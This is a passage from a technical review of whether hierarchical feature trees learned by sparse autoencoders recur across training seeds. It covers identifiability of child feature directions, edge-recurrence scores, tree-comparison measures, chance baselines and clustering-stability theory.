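The terms containing $k$ cancel, so the two sides are equal. The right-hand side describes a different dictionary, in which the child's direction is $a_c - k a_p$. It gives the same reconstruction with the same number of active features on every input, as long as $z_p + k z_c$ stays above zero wherever the parent was active. If "jazz" could fire without "music", the new dictionary would have to switch "music" on or give it a negative activation for those inputs. When the child always fires with its parent, the data determine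 when the child fires but not its direction.

In a simple case, $a_p$ and $a_c$ are unit vectors at right angles, and an input has $z_p = 3$ and $z_c = 1$.

| $k$ | Parent's activation | Child's direction | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $a_c$ | $3a_p + a_c$ |
| 1 | 4 | $a_c - a_p$ | $4a_p + (a_c - a_p)$ |
| −1 | 2 | $a_c + a_p$ | $2a_p + (a_c + a_p)$ |

All three reconstructions are the same vector. Yet the child directions for $k = 1$ and $k = -1$ are at right angles to each other:

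$$(a_c - a_p)\cdot(a_c + a_p) = \lVert a_c\rVert^2 - \lVert a_p\rVert^2 = 0.$$

If two runs converged to these solutions, they would have the same child feature, firing on the same inputs, but the cosine between its two decoder directions would be zero. Each direction has a cosine of 0.707 with $a_c$, so both would narrowly match the original child but not each other.

When $k = -1$, $z_p - z_c$ must be at least zero on every input, because SAE activations cannot be negative. For the parent to stay active wherever the child fires, the difference must be strictly positive there. If $z_p$ and $z_c$ are equal, the parent switches off and the result is full absorption. Chanin and colleagues studied the identity for this reason. Peng and colleagues allow a child to be more active than its parent, and under that assumption only $k \geq 0$ is safe for every input.

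A TopK loss is the same for all three solutions, although one of them might be easier for an encoder to compute. Some SAEs instead penalise the sum of activations, which for this input is 4 for $k = 0$, 5.41 for $k = 1$ and 3.41 for $k = -1$ when every direction has unit length. This penalty pushes training towards negative values of $k$, up to the point of absorption. If SAEs trained with it agreed on a child's direction across seeds, some of that agreement could come from the penalty.

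Activation correlation largely avoids the problem. Changing $k$ only rescales the child's activations, so the two versions of the child correlate perfectly. The parent's activations change, but usually not by enough to prevent a match. For example, if a tenth of the inputs concerned music, half of those concerned jazz, and the music and jazz features always activated on them at 3 and 1 respectively, the parents for $k = 1$ and $k = -1$ would correlate at 0.94. Peng and colleagues accordingly state their theorem about recovering hierarchies in terms of activations, not directions.

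Comparing the plane spanned by a parent and its child would also work, because that plane is the same for every $k$. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale, with features that don't reappear individually under a new seed together spanning subspaces that do. The identity may explain part of this result, but correlated features without a hierarchy could also produce it.

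The choice of $k$ can also affect which edges a method draws. Activation coverage stays the same as long as the parent remains active, but the reconstruction condition in *Tree SAE* compares decoder directions with a probe's direction. If that direction leans more towards $a_p$ than $a_c$, the child passes for $k = -1$ and fails for $k = 1$. An edge could therefore disappear between seeds even though both features fire exactly as before.

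How closely real SAEs fit the identity depends on their design. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane et al., 2025) introduced the H-SAE, which runs the small SAE containing a feature's children only when that feature is active. A child can therefore never fire without its parent, and the same is true in a Tree SAE. In an ordinary SAE with a coverage of 0.95, the identity fails on the remaining 5% of the child's inputs, which can lead training to favor one direction over another.

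### Scoring the edges

With the matches in place, a researcher can count how many edges recur. Let $E_m$ be the set of first-run edges whose two features both have matches, and let $K$ be the number of those edges that also exist between the matching features in the second run. There are two ways to turn $K$ into a score:

$$R = \frac{K}{|E|}, \qquad R_{m} = \frac{K}{|E_m|}.$$

$R$ is the edge recurrence defined earlier, which counts all edges. $R_m$ is the recurrence among edges whose two features both have matches, so it measures whether links recur separately from whether features are lost.

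Suppose the first tree has 1,000 edges and 70% of features have a match, independently of one another. Then $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of edges have matches at both ends, which leaves 490 edges to test. If 70% of those are present in the second tree, 343 edges recur. Edge recurrence is 34% overall and 70% conditional on both ends having matches. A paper could truthfully report either number, but they give very different impressions of the tree.

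The independence assumption is probably wrong. Parents fire more often than their children, and Peng and colleagues found that frequently active features were more likely to have matches when they compared dictionaries of different sizes. Whole branches may also be matched or missing together. If 70% of the edges have a matched parent and 70% have a matched child, the number of testable edges can range from 400 to 700. At the same conditional rate, between 280 and 490 edges would recur. A study therefore needs to report $|E_m|$ as well as the two scores.

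Edge recurrence also depends on which run comes first. If the second tree has ten times as many edges as the first, it may contain nearly all of the first tree's edges while most of its own have no counterpart in the first. Computing $R$ in both directions reveals this asymmetry. This matters most for methods that allow several parents, because a very dense graph would contain almost any edge.

A more lenient score would count ancestors as well as parents, so that an edge is not lost just because one run lacks an intermediate feature such as "jazz". In one dictionary of 131,072 features, Peng and colleagues found 154,316 pairs in which one feature qualified as an ancestor of the other. They then deleted each link that a two-step path could replace, which left 114,762 parent-child edges. About a quarter of the qualifying links therefore depended on whether an intermediate feature was present.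 Scoring all 154,316 pairs would avoid that dependence but would not test whether the intermediate levels recur.

Optimal transport suggests a score that copes with splits. Each first-run edge $(p,c)$ can receive credit for every second-run edge $(q,d)$ in proportion to the transported fractions:

$$R_{soft} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(p,c)\in E}\;\sum_{(q,d)\in E'} T_{pq}\,T_{cd}.$$

Suppose half the mass of "jazz" goes to "bebop" and half to "swing", and both are children of "music" in the second run. The edge from "music" to "jazz" then scores 1. Under one-to-one matching, the edge would count as kept or lost depending on whether "jazz" had a match. Suvorikova and colleagues compare dictionaries, not trees, so this extension is untested.

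### Comparing whole trees

Biologists have measures for comparing whole evolutionary trees, and statisticians have measures for comparing whole trees of clusters. A literature search found no paper that applies these measures to SAE feature trees. The closest work on SAEs, *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026), applies a graph comparison method to individual features within one dictionary.

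The Robinson-Foulds distance, the most common measure, treats a tree as a collection of groups, one for each internal branch. The distance is the number of groups that occur in exactly one of the two trees (Tahiri, Fichet and Makarenkov, 2021, *Building alternative consensus trees and supertrees using k-means*). Suppose one tree groups "bebop" with "swing" and "techno" with "trance", while another groups "bebop" with "techno" and "swing" with "trance". Each tree has two groups that the other lacks, so the distance is 4. For rooted trees with $n$ leaves and only two-way branches, the maximum is $2(n-2)$, which is also 4 here. *On the evolutionary history of a simulated disc galaxy* (2023), which applies the method to astronomy, divides by this maximum to get a similarity between 0 and 1.

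The measure is coarse, as *Discriminative Measures for Comparison of Phylogenetic Trees* (2013) notes, and one misplaced leaf can change it greatly. For example, a tree on five leaves might have the nested groups {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D}. Moving A to the top gives {B, C}, {B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The two trees share no groups, so the distance is 6, the maximum, even though the other four leaves keep their arrangement. *Monitoring the Dynamic Networks of Stock Returns* (2022) rejected the ordinary Robinson-Foulds distance for this reason and used a measure based on the information that groups share.

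Feature trees also differ from the evolutionary trees for which the distance was designed, where the species are at the tips and the internal branches are unnamed. In a feature tree, internal nodes such as "music" and "jazz" are features too. If "music" had "jazz" as its only child and "jazz" had "John Coltrane" as its only child, all three would define the same group of leaves, and the distance would not distinguish them. The distance also does not apply to features with several parents.

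Cophenetic measures use the depth at which two leaves join. The leaves for two saxophonists might join at "jazz", while those for a saxophonist and a rapper might join only at "music". Computing this depth for every pair of leaves in both trees gives two lists of numbers to compare. *Cophenetic metrics for phylogenetic trees, after Sokal and Rohlf* (2013) found very low correlation between such distances and the Robinson-Foulds distance, so a study's conclusions could depend on which it used. The better-known cophenetic correlation coefficient usually serves another purpose. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) defines it as the correlation between the original distances in a network and the distances in a tree built from them, which measures how tree-like the network is. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*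 (2025) uses it the same way for clusterings based on the similarity of neural representations. A high value does not show whether a second run would give the same tree.

A consensus tree can combine three or more runs. The majority-rule version keeps every group that appears in more than half of the trees, and Tahiri and colleagues note that it has the smallest total Robinson-Foulds distance to the originals. A group's support value is the share of runs that contain it. With three seeds, that value can only be one third, two thirds or one for any group that appears, so a useful consensus needs more runs than most SAE studies have trained. A consensus tree can also hide a stable disagreement. If 60% of runs placed Coltrane under "jazz" and 40% under a feature for biographies, the tree would show only the first arrangement. An equivalent problem arises in genetics because genes can have different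 histories, and Tahiri and colleagues handle it by sorting the trees into clusters and building a consensus for each.

Support values in biology usually come from resampling the data, following a proposal by Felsenstein. *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (Bongiorno, Miccichè and Mantegna, 2019) uses resampling to test each group against the larger group that contains it. In one example, the members of a group joined at a dissimilarity of 0.95, and the group joined the next group at 0.96. The order reversed in a third of the resampled data sets, so the group was not reliably distinct. When the first value was 0.88, the order reversed in only 0.3% of them. The same test would be useful for features whose best and second-best parents are nearly tied.

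Part of a tree can be stable while the rest is noise. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (Wu, Bien and Panigrahi, 2026) illustrates this with 30 points in two true clusters. Adding a little randomness to the clustering algorithm left the two clusters intact but changed the order in which points merged within each. A single score for the whole tree would average over these two levels, whereas support values show the level at which agreement stops.

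All of these measures require both trees to have the same leaves. When the leaves differ, *Evaluating strategies of phylogenetic analyses by the coherence of their results* (2013) says that researchers must cut the trees down to their shared leaves, and that this may raise important issues. Supertree methods can combine trees that share only some of their leaves, but Tahiri and colleagues point out that most of these methods give approximate solutions to problems too hard to solve exactly.

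Researchers can avoid matching features altogether by building both trees over the same inputs. The leaves are then passages of text, which are identical in every run and every model. Gray, Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical clustering with dot products recovers hidden tree structure*, repeatedly merge the two groups of data points with the highest average dot product. To compare the result with another tree, they take the height $m(i,j)$ at which each pair of points joins and compute the merge distortion,

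$$\max_{i,j}\,\lvert m(i,j) - m'(i,j)\rvert,$$

which is the largest disagreement about any pair. For two models, the heights would first need a common scale.

If two SAEs both reconstruct a layer accurately, clustering their reconstructions would give almost the same tree twice, whatever features they had learned, because dot products between the reconstructions would nearly equal those between the original activations. It is safer to use the set of inputs on which each feature fires, which keeps the SAE's own divisions in the test. These sets overlap and nest, and Bongiorno and colleagues use a form of mutual information that can compare overlapping groups. A high score would still not identify which edges had recurred.

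| Measure | What the trees must share | Effect of dropping unmatched features |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson-Foulds distance | The same leaves, each appearing once | Groups that differed only in the dropped leaves become identical, which favours agreement |
| Cophenetic comparison | The same leaves and a comparable depth scale | Broad, frequent branches dominate, and dropping intermediate features changes the depths |
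| Consensus tree | The same leaves in every run | The tree shrinks with each added run, and support refers only to the survivors |
| Tree over shared inputs | The same inputs | None, because no features need matching, but the choice of inputs takes over the same role |

The loss can be large. If each of the other four runs in a set of five independently matched 70% of the first run's features, only 24% of those features would have a match in all four. These would probably be the most frequent features, whose places in the tree may also be the most stable.

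### How much agreement to expect by chance

The weakest baseline assigns each child a parent uniformly at random. For the largest dictionary of a Hierarchical SAE, each edge then recurs with the 1-in-8,192 chance mentioned earlier. The 490 testable edges in the worked example would therefore yield an average of 0.06 recurring edges. Almost any real method would beat this baseline, including one that attached every child to the most frequent feature.

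A better baseline keeps each parent's number of children and shuffles which children it has. Let $q_p$ be the share of children that belong to parent $p$ in the first run, and $q'_{m(p)}$ the share belonging to its match in the second. The chance that a shuffled edge recurs is

$$\sum_p q_p\, q'_{m(p)}.$$

If all 8,192 parents have equal shares of the children, the expected fraction of testable edges preserved by shuffling is again 1 in 8,192. If 100 of them have half the children in both runs, it rises to about 1 in 400. If a single feature, like the meaningless one that *Tree SAE* found in GPT-2 small, were the parent of 60% of the children in both runs, shuffling would preserve at least 36% of the testable edges, or 176 of the 490. The observed 343 would then be about twice what shuffling preserves, instead of several thousand times.

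Comparisons need a separate control for activation frequency. If two features fire independently, the expected coverage of the child is the share of inputs on which the parent fires. A parent active on 20% of inputs would therefore cover about 20% of an unrelated child's activations by chance. Peng and colleagues guard against this when they draw edges by requiring coverage to be at least five times the parent's overall activation rate. They also require a cautious lower estimate of coverage to be at least 0.70, so the fivefold rule mainly affects parents that fire on more than 14% of inputs. The fivefold rule filters edges within one dictionary but does not estimate how many would recur by chance.

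A researcher could build a baseline for recurrence by replacing each parent with a random feature of similar frequency. If "music" were one of 50 candidates, a random choice would pick it one time in 50. At that rate, about 10 of 490 testable edges would match by chance. The shuffle could also preserve the number of children each parent has, but a narrow frequency band may then allow few different shuffles.

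Matching features by their activations raises the baseline further when the edges also come from activations. If every matched pair fired on exactly the same inputs, coverage would be identical in the two runs and every testable edge would recur automatically. In practice, two features matched at a correlation of 0.7 would share only about 70% of their inputs, if both are rare, equally frequent and either on or off. The other 30% could include every input on which a narrow child fires, and the edge would then disappear.

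One way to measure this effect is to make noisy copies of the first run's features, each agreeing with its original exactly as well as the real match from the second run does. Drawing edges between the copies shows how many edges match quality alone would preserve. If the second run keeps no more edges than the copies do, its edge recurrence gives no evidence beyond its node recurrence. Matching by direction would make the edge test more independent, but it would lose some of the children whose directions the data don't determine.

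## Agreement between dictionaries trained from different random seeds

Changing the dictionary seed is the mildest test of recurrence, because the network, layer, data and dictionary size stay the same. Even so, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They used the strict count, in which a feature is shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both match it to the same feature in the other dictionary.

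### How many features return

Most of Paulo and Belrose's experiments used a smaller language model, Pythia-160M, and dictionaries of about 33,000 features. Dictionaries trained from two seeds shared 42% of their features. Features fell into two clusters, those with a close counterpart in the other dictionary and those with nothing similar. With nine seeds, about 35% of features still appeared in only one dictionary. That share fell slowly with each added seed, and the curve that fitted it best levelled off above zero, so adding more seeds would probably still leave some features without a counterpart.

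Some of the features without partners were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The nearest available partner in the other dictionary fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss an interpretable feature, and a tree built from that run will lack the corresponding node.

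Overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. Overlap was higher for SAEs that penalise the sum of activations than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because longer training increases both absorption and overlap. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, though the standard measure may not suit the part of the network they studied.

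"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" concludes that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a universal list of the features a model uses. It suggests treating feature discovery as dividing that space into useful categories, which researchers can then subdivide into a hierarchy. On this view, a feature tree can be useful without being the only good one.

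Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting a mean similarity of about 0.80 between matched features in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a mean similarity is a different quantity from a share above a threshold, and this mean was computed without the encoder. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features. The disagreement over architecture is harder to dismiss, since they found TopK SAEs more consistent than SAEs with an activation penalty. Many features in their penalised SAE almost never fired, which lowered its average and may explain the reversal.

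Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if both reconstruct the data perfectly, different sparse combinations of features always give different vectors, and the data contain enough of those combinations. A strict hierarchy does not meet the last condition, because no input contains "jazz" without "music". The data then do not determine the direction of "jazz", as the identity in the previous section showed. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that two SAEs will agree on the child features in a tree.

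### Reappearance across 96 runs

Two or three seeds can show how much overlap there is, but they say little about any single feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. Taking one run as the anchor, the researchers estimated how often each of its features reappears:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

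Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the anchor run, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of feature $j$ in run $k$. The rule lets several features share a match, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same results.

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. The researchers call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. By this definition, 52.2% of features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The paper's comparison of several models gives 44.7% and 8.0% for the same layer and dictionary size, so the shares are uncertain by a few points.

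The same features tend to reappear across runs, which helps when comparing several trees. If every feature independently had a 75% chance of reappearing in each run, only 32% would appear in all of four further runs. The stable features alone bring that share to at least 42%.

The design of the SAE changes these shares considerably. In the table, explained variance is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

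| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activation penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK (limit applies to a whole batch) | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several sparsity levels) | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
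| JumpReLU (learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The penalised SAE was by far the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose had also found, but it reconstructed the activations less well than a TopK SAE with about as many active features. HierarchicalTopK improved stability less, but it also lost less reconstruction quality. Its added constraint reduces the number of equally good solutions a training run can reach, and the nested designs used for feature trees may be more stable for the same reason.

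With more training, the unstable share fell at first and then flattened at about 8%, where it remained after 10 billion tokens. The effect of a wider dictionary depended on the model. When the dictionary grew fourfold, the unstable share fell from 8.0% to 5.1% on layer 7 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% on the same layer of Pythia-160M.

All of these runs used the same data in the same order, so only the SAE's initial weights varied. Paulo and Belrose also fixed the order. Dictionaries trained on the data in different orders might agree less, in which case these figures overestimate agreement between fully independent runs.

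As a control, the researchers also trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features collapsed across a wide range of matching thresholds. Automatic descriptions of these SAEs' features could still score well, so cross-seed recurrence detected a failure that interpretability scores did not reveal. Agreement on single features is clearly higher for the trained GPT-2 than for this baseline, but the study did not draw hierarchy edges between features.

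### What the unstable features contribute

Unstable features mostly respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in those of 4.1% of unstable features and 32.0% of stable ones. One unstable feature fired on words beginning with "Tor", and one stable feature fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

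*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested how much stable and unstable features matter by removing a number of stable features from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, but the unstable group still accounted for more firings in total. Removing the unstable group barely changed the explained variance, whereas removing the stable group reduced it substantially. When the reduced reconstructions were put back into GPT-2, removing stable features also worsened next-word prediction much more than removing unstable ones.

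Weak features can together account for much of the difference between two dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted features in three language models by total squared activation. The weakest features, which together accounted for 10% of the total, contributed 28% to 40% of the measured disagreement between seeds. The strongest, which accounted for half of the total, contributed only 16% to 29%. A tree comparison that weights every edge equally would therefore probably show less agreement between seeds than one that weights edges by how active their features are.

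### Different axes in the same region

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of several ways to describe something that every run has found. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* favours the second explanation and supports it with the geometry of the decoder directions. The researchers arranged the directions of each group in a matrix with singular values $\sigma_k$ and computed its effective rank,

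$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

which is roughly the number of dimensions that the directions fill. Unstable features filled 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The main axes of one run's unstable features also described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own axes did.

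This is weaker evidence than the phrase "reproducible subspace" suggests, because the subspace is so large. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would, on average, capture 60% of the variance of any set of directions.

In a synthetic experiment that illustrates the proposed mechanism, researchers planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature learned from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Two directions are enough to describe any point in a plane, so many other sets of features could replace the planted 20. The runs still agreed on the plane itself more than chance would predict.

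The 20 planted features were still in the data. The researchers took inputs on which exactly one unstable feature was active and added the SAE's reconstruction error back to that feature's contribution. Grouping the results into 20 clusters recovered many of the planted directions more closely. The method requires knowing the number of planted features in advance, and the repaired dictionary did not reconstruct the data any better, but the recovery shows that the SAEs had missed real individual features. The experiment shows that this mechanism can cause instability, but not that it causes most of the instability in GPT-2.

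### Predicting stability from one run

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which features would recur, because training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M from three seeds, again with a fixed data order. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs and as unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out features with a match in only one of the other runs and features that rarely fired.

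A classifier using six statistics to distinguish stable from unstable features reached an AUROC of 0.869. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best single statistic was neighbour crowding, which scored 0.816. It is the average cosine between a feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Activation frequency scored only 0.610.

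Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, although the researchers had expected every seed to find an isolated direction and to divide a crowded region in its own way. A crowded region may contain so many directions that some neighbour always passes the 0.7 threshold. To test this explanation, they compared when the features fired. Stable features and their matches had a median activation correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had 0.03 or less, and agreement was highest in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary. The other runs had therefore found the same feature rather than just a nearby one.

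This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the shared-subspace account, but the two findings concern different properties. Twenty features in a plane are unstable because they outnumber the dimensions available to them. A feature can have ten close neighbours without this being true of the group, and unstable features can be confined to a smaller region without being especially close together.

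The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models, with an AUROC of about 0.85 on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, but this rose to 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model.

### Matched features with different effects

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, whether matched features have the same effect. The test removes a feature's contribution at one layer and records the change $\delta$ in the model's output. It then does the same with the matching feature from another seed, which gives $\delta'$, and computes the error

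$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. In these experiments the seed changed the order of the training data as well as the initial weights.

Only 12% of matched pairs passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when the researchers shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions, so even 12% is far above chance. But 208 of the 512 strongest matches at layer 6 of DINOv2, which had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, failed.

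The same comparison at the edited layer, before the rest of the network runs, helps to explain the failures. There the error equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations, and $r$ is the strength of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. Whatever the value of $r$, the error cannot fall below $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair therefore needs $c\rho$ of at least 0.87 to pass at that layer, and a match at the customary threshold of 0.7 would fail even if both features always fired together. The error at this layer predicted the outcome at the output for about 99% of pairs.

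Splitting explains few of the failures. If the other run had divided a feature among several narrower ones, a combination of them should reproduce its effect. To test this, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of all the second dictionary's features to each original feature. In every setting, this replacement passed for at most 11 of the weakly matched pairs, which numbered between 544 and 2,048. A feature missing from one run usually can't be rebuilt from that run's other features, even if both runs cover the same region of activation space.

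### Training for consistency

Several changes to training can raise agreement between seeds. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extended the Matryoshka design so that each feature ends its own nested group. The first feature is trained to reconstruct the input as well as it can alone, the first two as well as they can together, and so on. This gives each position in the dictionary a definite role, whereas reordering the features of an ordinary SAE doesn't change the loss.

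On artificial data with 100 planted features, average similarity across seeds was 0.664 for the ordered SAE, 0.572 for an ordinary SAE and 0.538 for a Matryoshka SAE with fixed groups. The ordered SAE's advantage over the ordinary one was much larger in similarity to the planted features (0.814 against 0.479). On Gemma 2 2B, the ordered SAE's early features agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but its later features agreed less, and its average over the whole dictionary was lower. On Pythia-70M, the ordered SAE was more consistent than a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen groups only for about the first 128 of 4,096 features, and it was less consistent than a Matryoshka SAE with fixed groups.

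A simpler change is to penalise large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and raised the share of live features common to three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also left only about 10% of the dictionary live. In the one setting with published counts, 1,699 of 16,384 features remained live, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The researchers suspect that the penalty works mostly by selecting a smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small unpenalised SAE to check. Their baseline agreement was also unusually low, since Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable at the same layer of the same model. The penalty might do less for an SAE that is already fairly consistent across seeds.

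Researchers can also combine runs after training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. Archetypal SAEs instead tie each direction to examples from the training data.

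For feature trees, a higher score from any of these methods is ambiguous, because a penalty that eliminates rare features may raise the share of edges that recur by removing most of the tree's lower branches. Studies that compare training methods should therefore report the number of recurring edges and the depth of the tree as well as that share.

### Likely consequences for trees

None of these studies drew edges, so applying their results to trees requires inference. The upper levels of a tree will probably recur more consistently than the lower ones, because parents usually fire more often than their children. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity between matched features rose from 0.514 for the rarest to 0.964 for the most frequent. Results from the ordered SAEs on Gemma 2 2B also support this prediction, although their training favours the early features by design.

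Frequency alone is a weak predictor of stability, though. It was only slightly predictive in Pythia-70M and not at all in Lim and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose found many frequent features with no match in any other run. The descriptions give somewhat better support, since stable features more often concern phrases, grammar and meaning, but they don't show that parents are more stable than their own children. For example, a feature for words beginning with "Tor" may not belong in a tree of subjects such as music and jazz, and if so, its instability would not be evidence against that tree.

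Sibling features may recur less reliably than their parent when many of them share a few dimensions, as with the 20 planted features in a plane. Suppose the differences between styles of jazz lay in such a region. One run might divide jazz into bebop and swing, and another into small groups and big bands. The "jazz" feature would recur but its children would not, so every edge beneath it would be lost even though both runs had subdivided the same material. Closeness between siblings would not be enough to cause this, because crowded features usually recur.

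A researcher could look for such cases by comparing the subspace that a parent's children span in each run, with random subspaces of the same dimension as a baseline. If the subspace recurs but the individual children do not, the parent is a reasonable place to cut the tree, because any finer division would depend on the seed.

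## Why a tree can recur and still be wrong

A branch that appears under every seed may still be wrong, because all the runs share a training objective that can lead to the same mistake each time. Statisticians who study clustering and biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees have worked on this problem.

### Stability in clustering

Clustering algorithms sort data points into groups without labels. One of the most common, k-means, places $k$ centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. With no labels to check against, researchers often choose $k$ by stability. They cluster several samples of the data and keep the $k$ that gives the most similar groups across samples. The reasoning resembles the case for recurrence. If $k$ is too large, the algorithm has to split a real group, and it may split a different one each time.

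Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál analysed this reasoning mathematically in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. They define instability as the expected disagreement between the clusterings of two independent samples as the samples grow. They prove that if the objective has a single best clustering of the underlying distribution, an algorithm that always finds the best clustering of its sample becomes perfectly stable. This is because large samples rank the possible clusterings almost exactly as the full distribution does, so the best clusterings of two large samples are nearly the same. The proof does not require those clusterings to match any real groups, and an algorithm that puts every point in one group is also perfectly stable.

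Ben-David, Pál and Simon (2007), in *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, proved that k-means is stable on a distribution with finitely many possible values if and only if the best clustering is unique.

An example from the first paper has points spread evenly within each of two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. There are two groups, so $k = 3$ is wrong. If the intervals hold equal shares of the points, two solutions tie, with centres at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14. Different samples then give different clusterings, and this instability is a sign of the error. If the second interval instead holds 51% of the points, splitting it is the single best solution, with an average squared distance to the nearest centre of 0.823, compared with 0.843 for splitting the first. With samples of 100 points, the other split would still often fit better by chance, but with samples of 100,000 it almost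 never would. A slight asymmetry and more data have made the wrong number of groups stable.

Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, calls the implication "distressing" but argues that it largely comes from assuming that the algorithm always finds the best solution. Real k-means starts from random centres and often stops at a local optimum, a solution that small adjustments cannot improve. Bubeck and colleagues studied k-means on two well-separated bell-shaped groups, using a suitable random starting procedure. The algorithm was stable with $k = 2$, but with $k = 3$ it split the first group about half the time and the second group the other half. In this case, instability does show that $k$ is too large. When $k$ is too small, stability depends on small details of the data.

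SAE training is closer to this realistic case, since it also starts at random and can reach different solutions. Changing the dictionary seed should therefore reveal many arbitrary splits. But von Luxburg gives two conditions for the optimistic results, and SAEs may not meet either. First, the number of groups must be around ten, not a hundred, and dictionaries have thousands of features. Second, the method must be able to represent the true structure. K-means cannot recover long or curved groups for any value of $k$, so its stability is uninformative for such data.

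*Stability of Density-Based Clustering* (Rinaldo, Singh and colleagues, 2010) defines clusters as regions where the data are denser than some level. Raising the level breaks large regions into smaller ones inside them, which gives a tree. The bandwidth controls how much the density estimate is smoothed. At a fixed level, instability falls to zero as the bandwidth approaches zero, but only because the regions shrink to almost nothing. At larger bandwidths, instability rises and then falls again, and a bandwidth at that second low point can be a good choice. A feature tree with only a few broad features left might likewise recur perfectly because it contains little that could vary.

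### Strong support for a wrong evolutionary tree

In *Confidence limits on phylogenies* (1985), Felsenstein proposed using the bootstrap, a resampling method, to measure support for groups in an evolutionary tree. A biologist keeps all the species, draws their recorded characters (such as positions in a DNA sequence) at random with replacement, rebuilds the tree, and repeats this many times. A group's support is the fraction of rebuilt trees that contain it.

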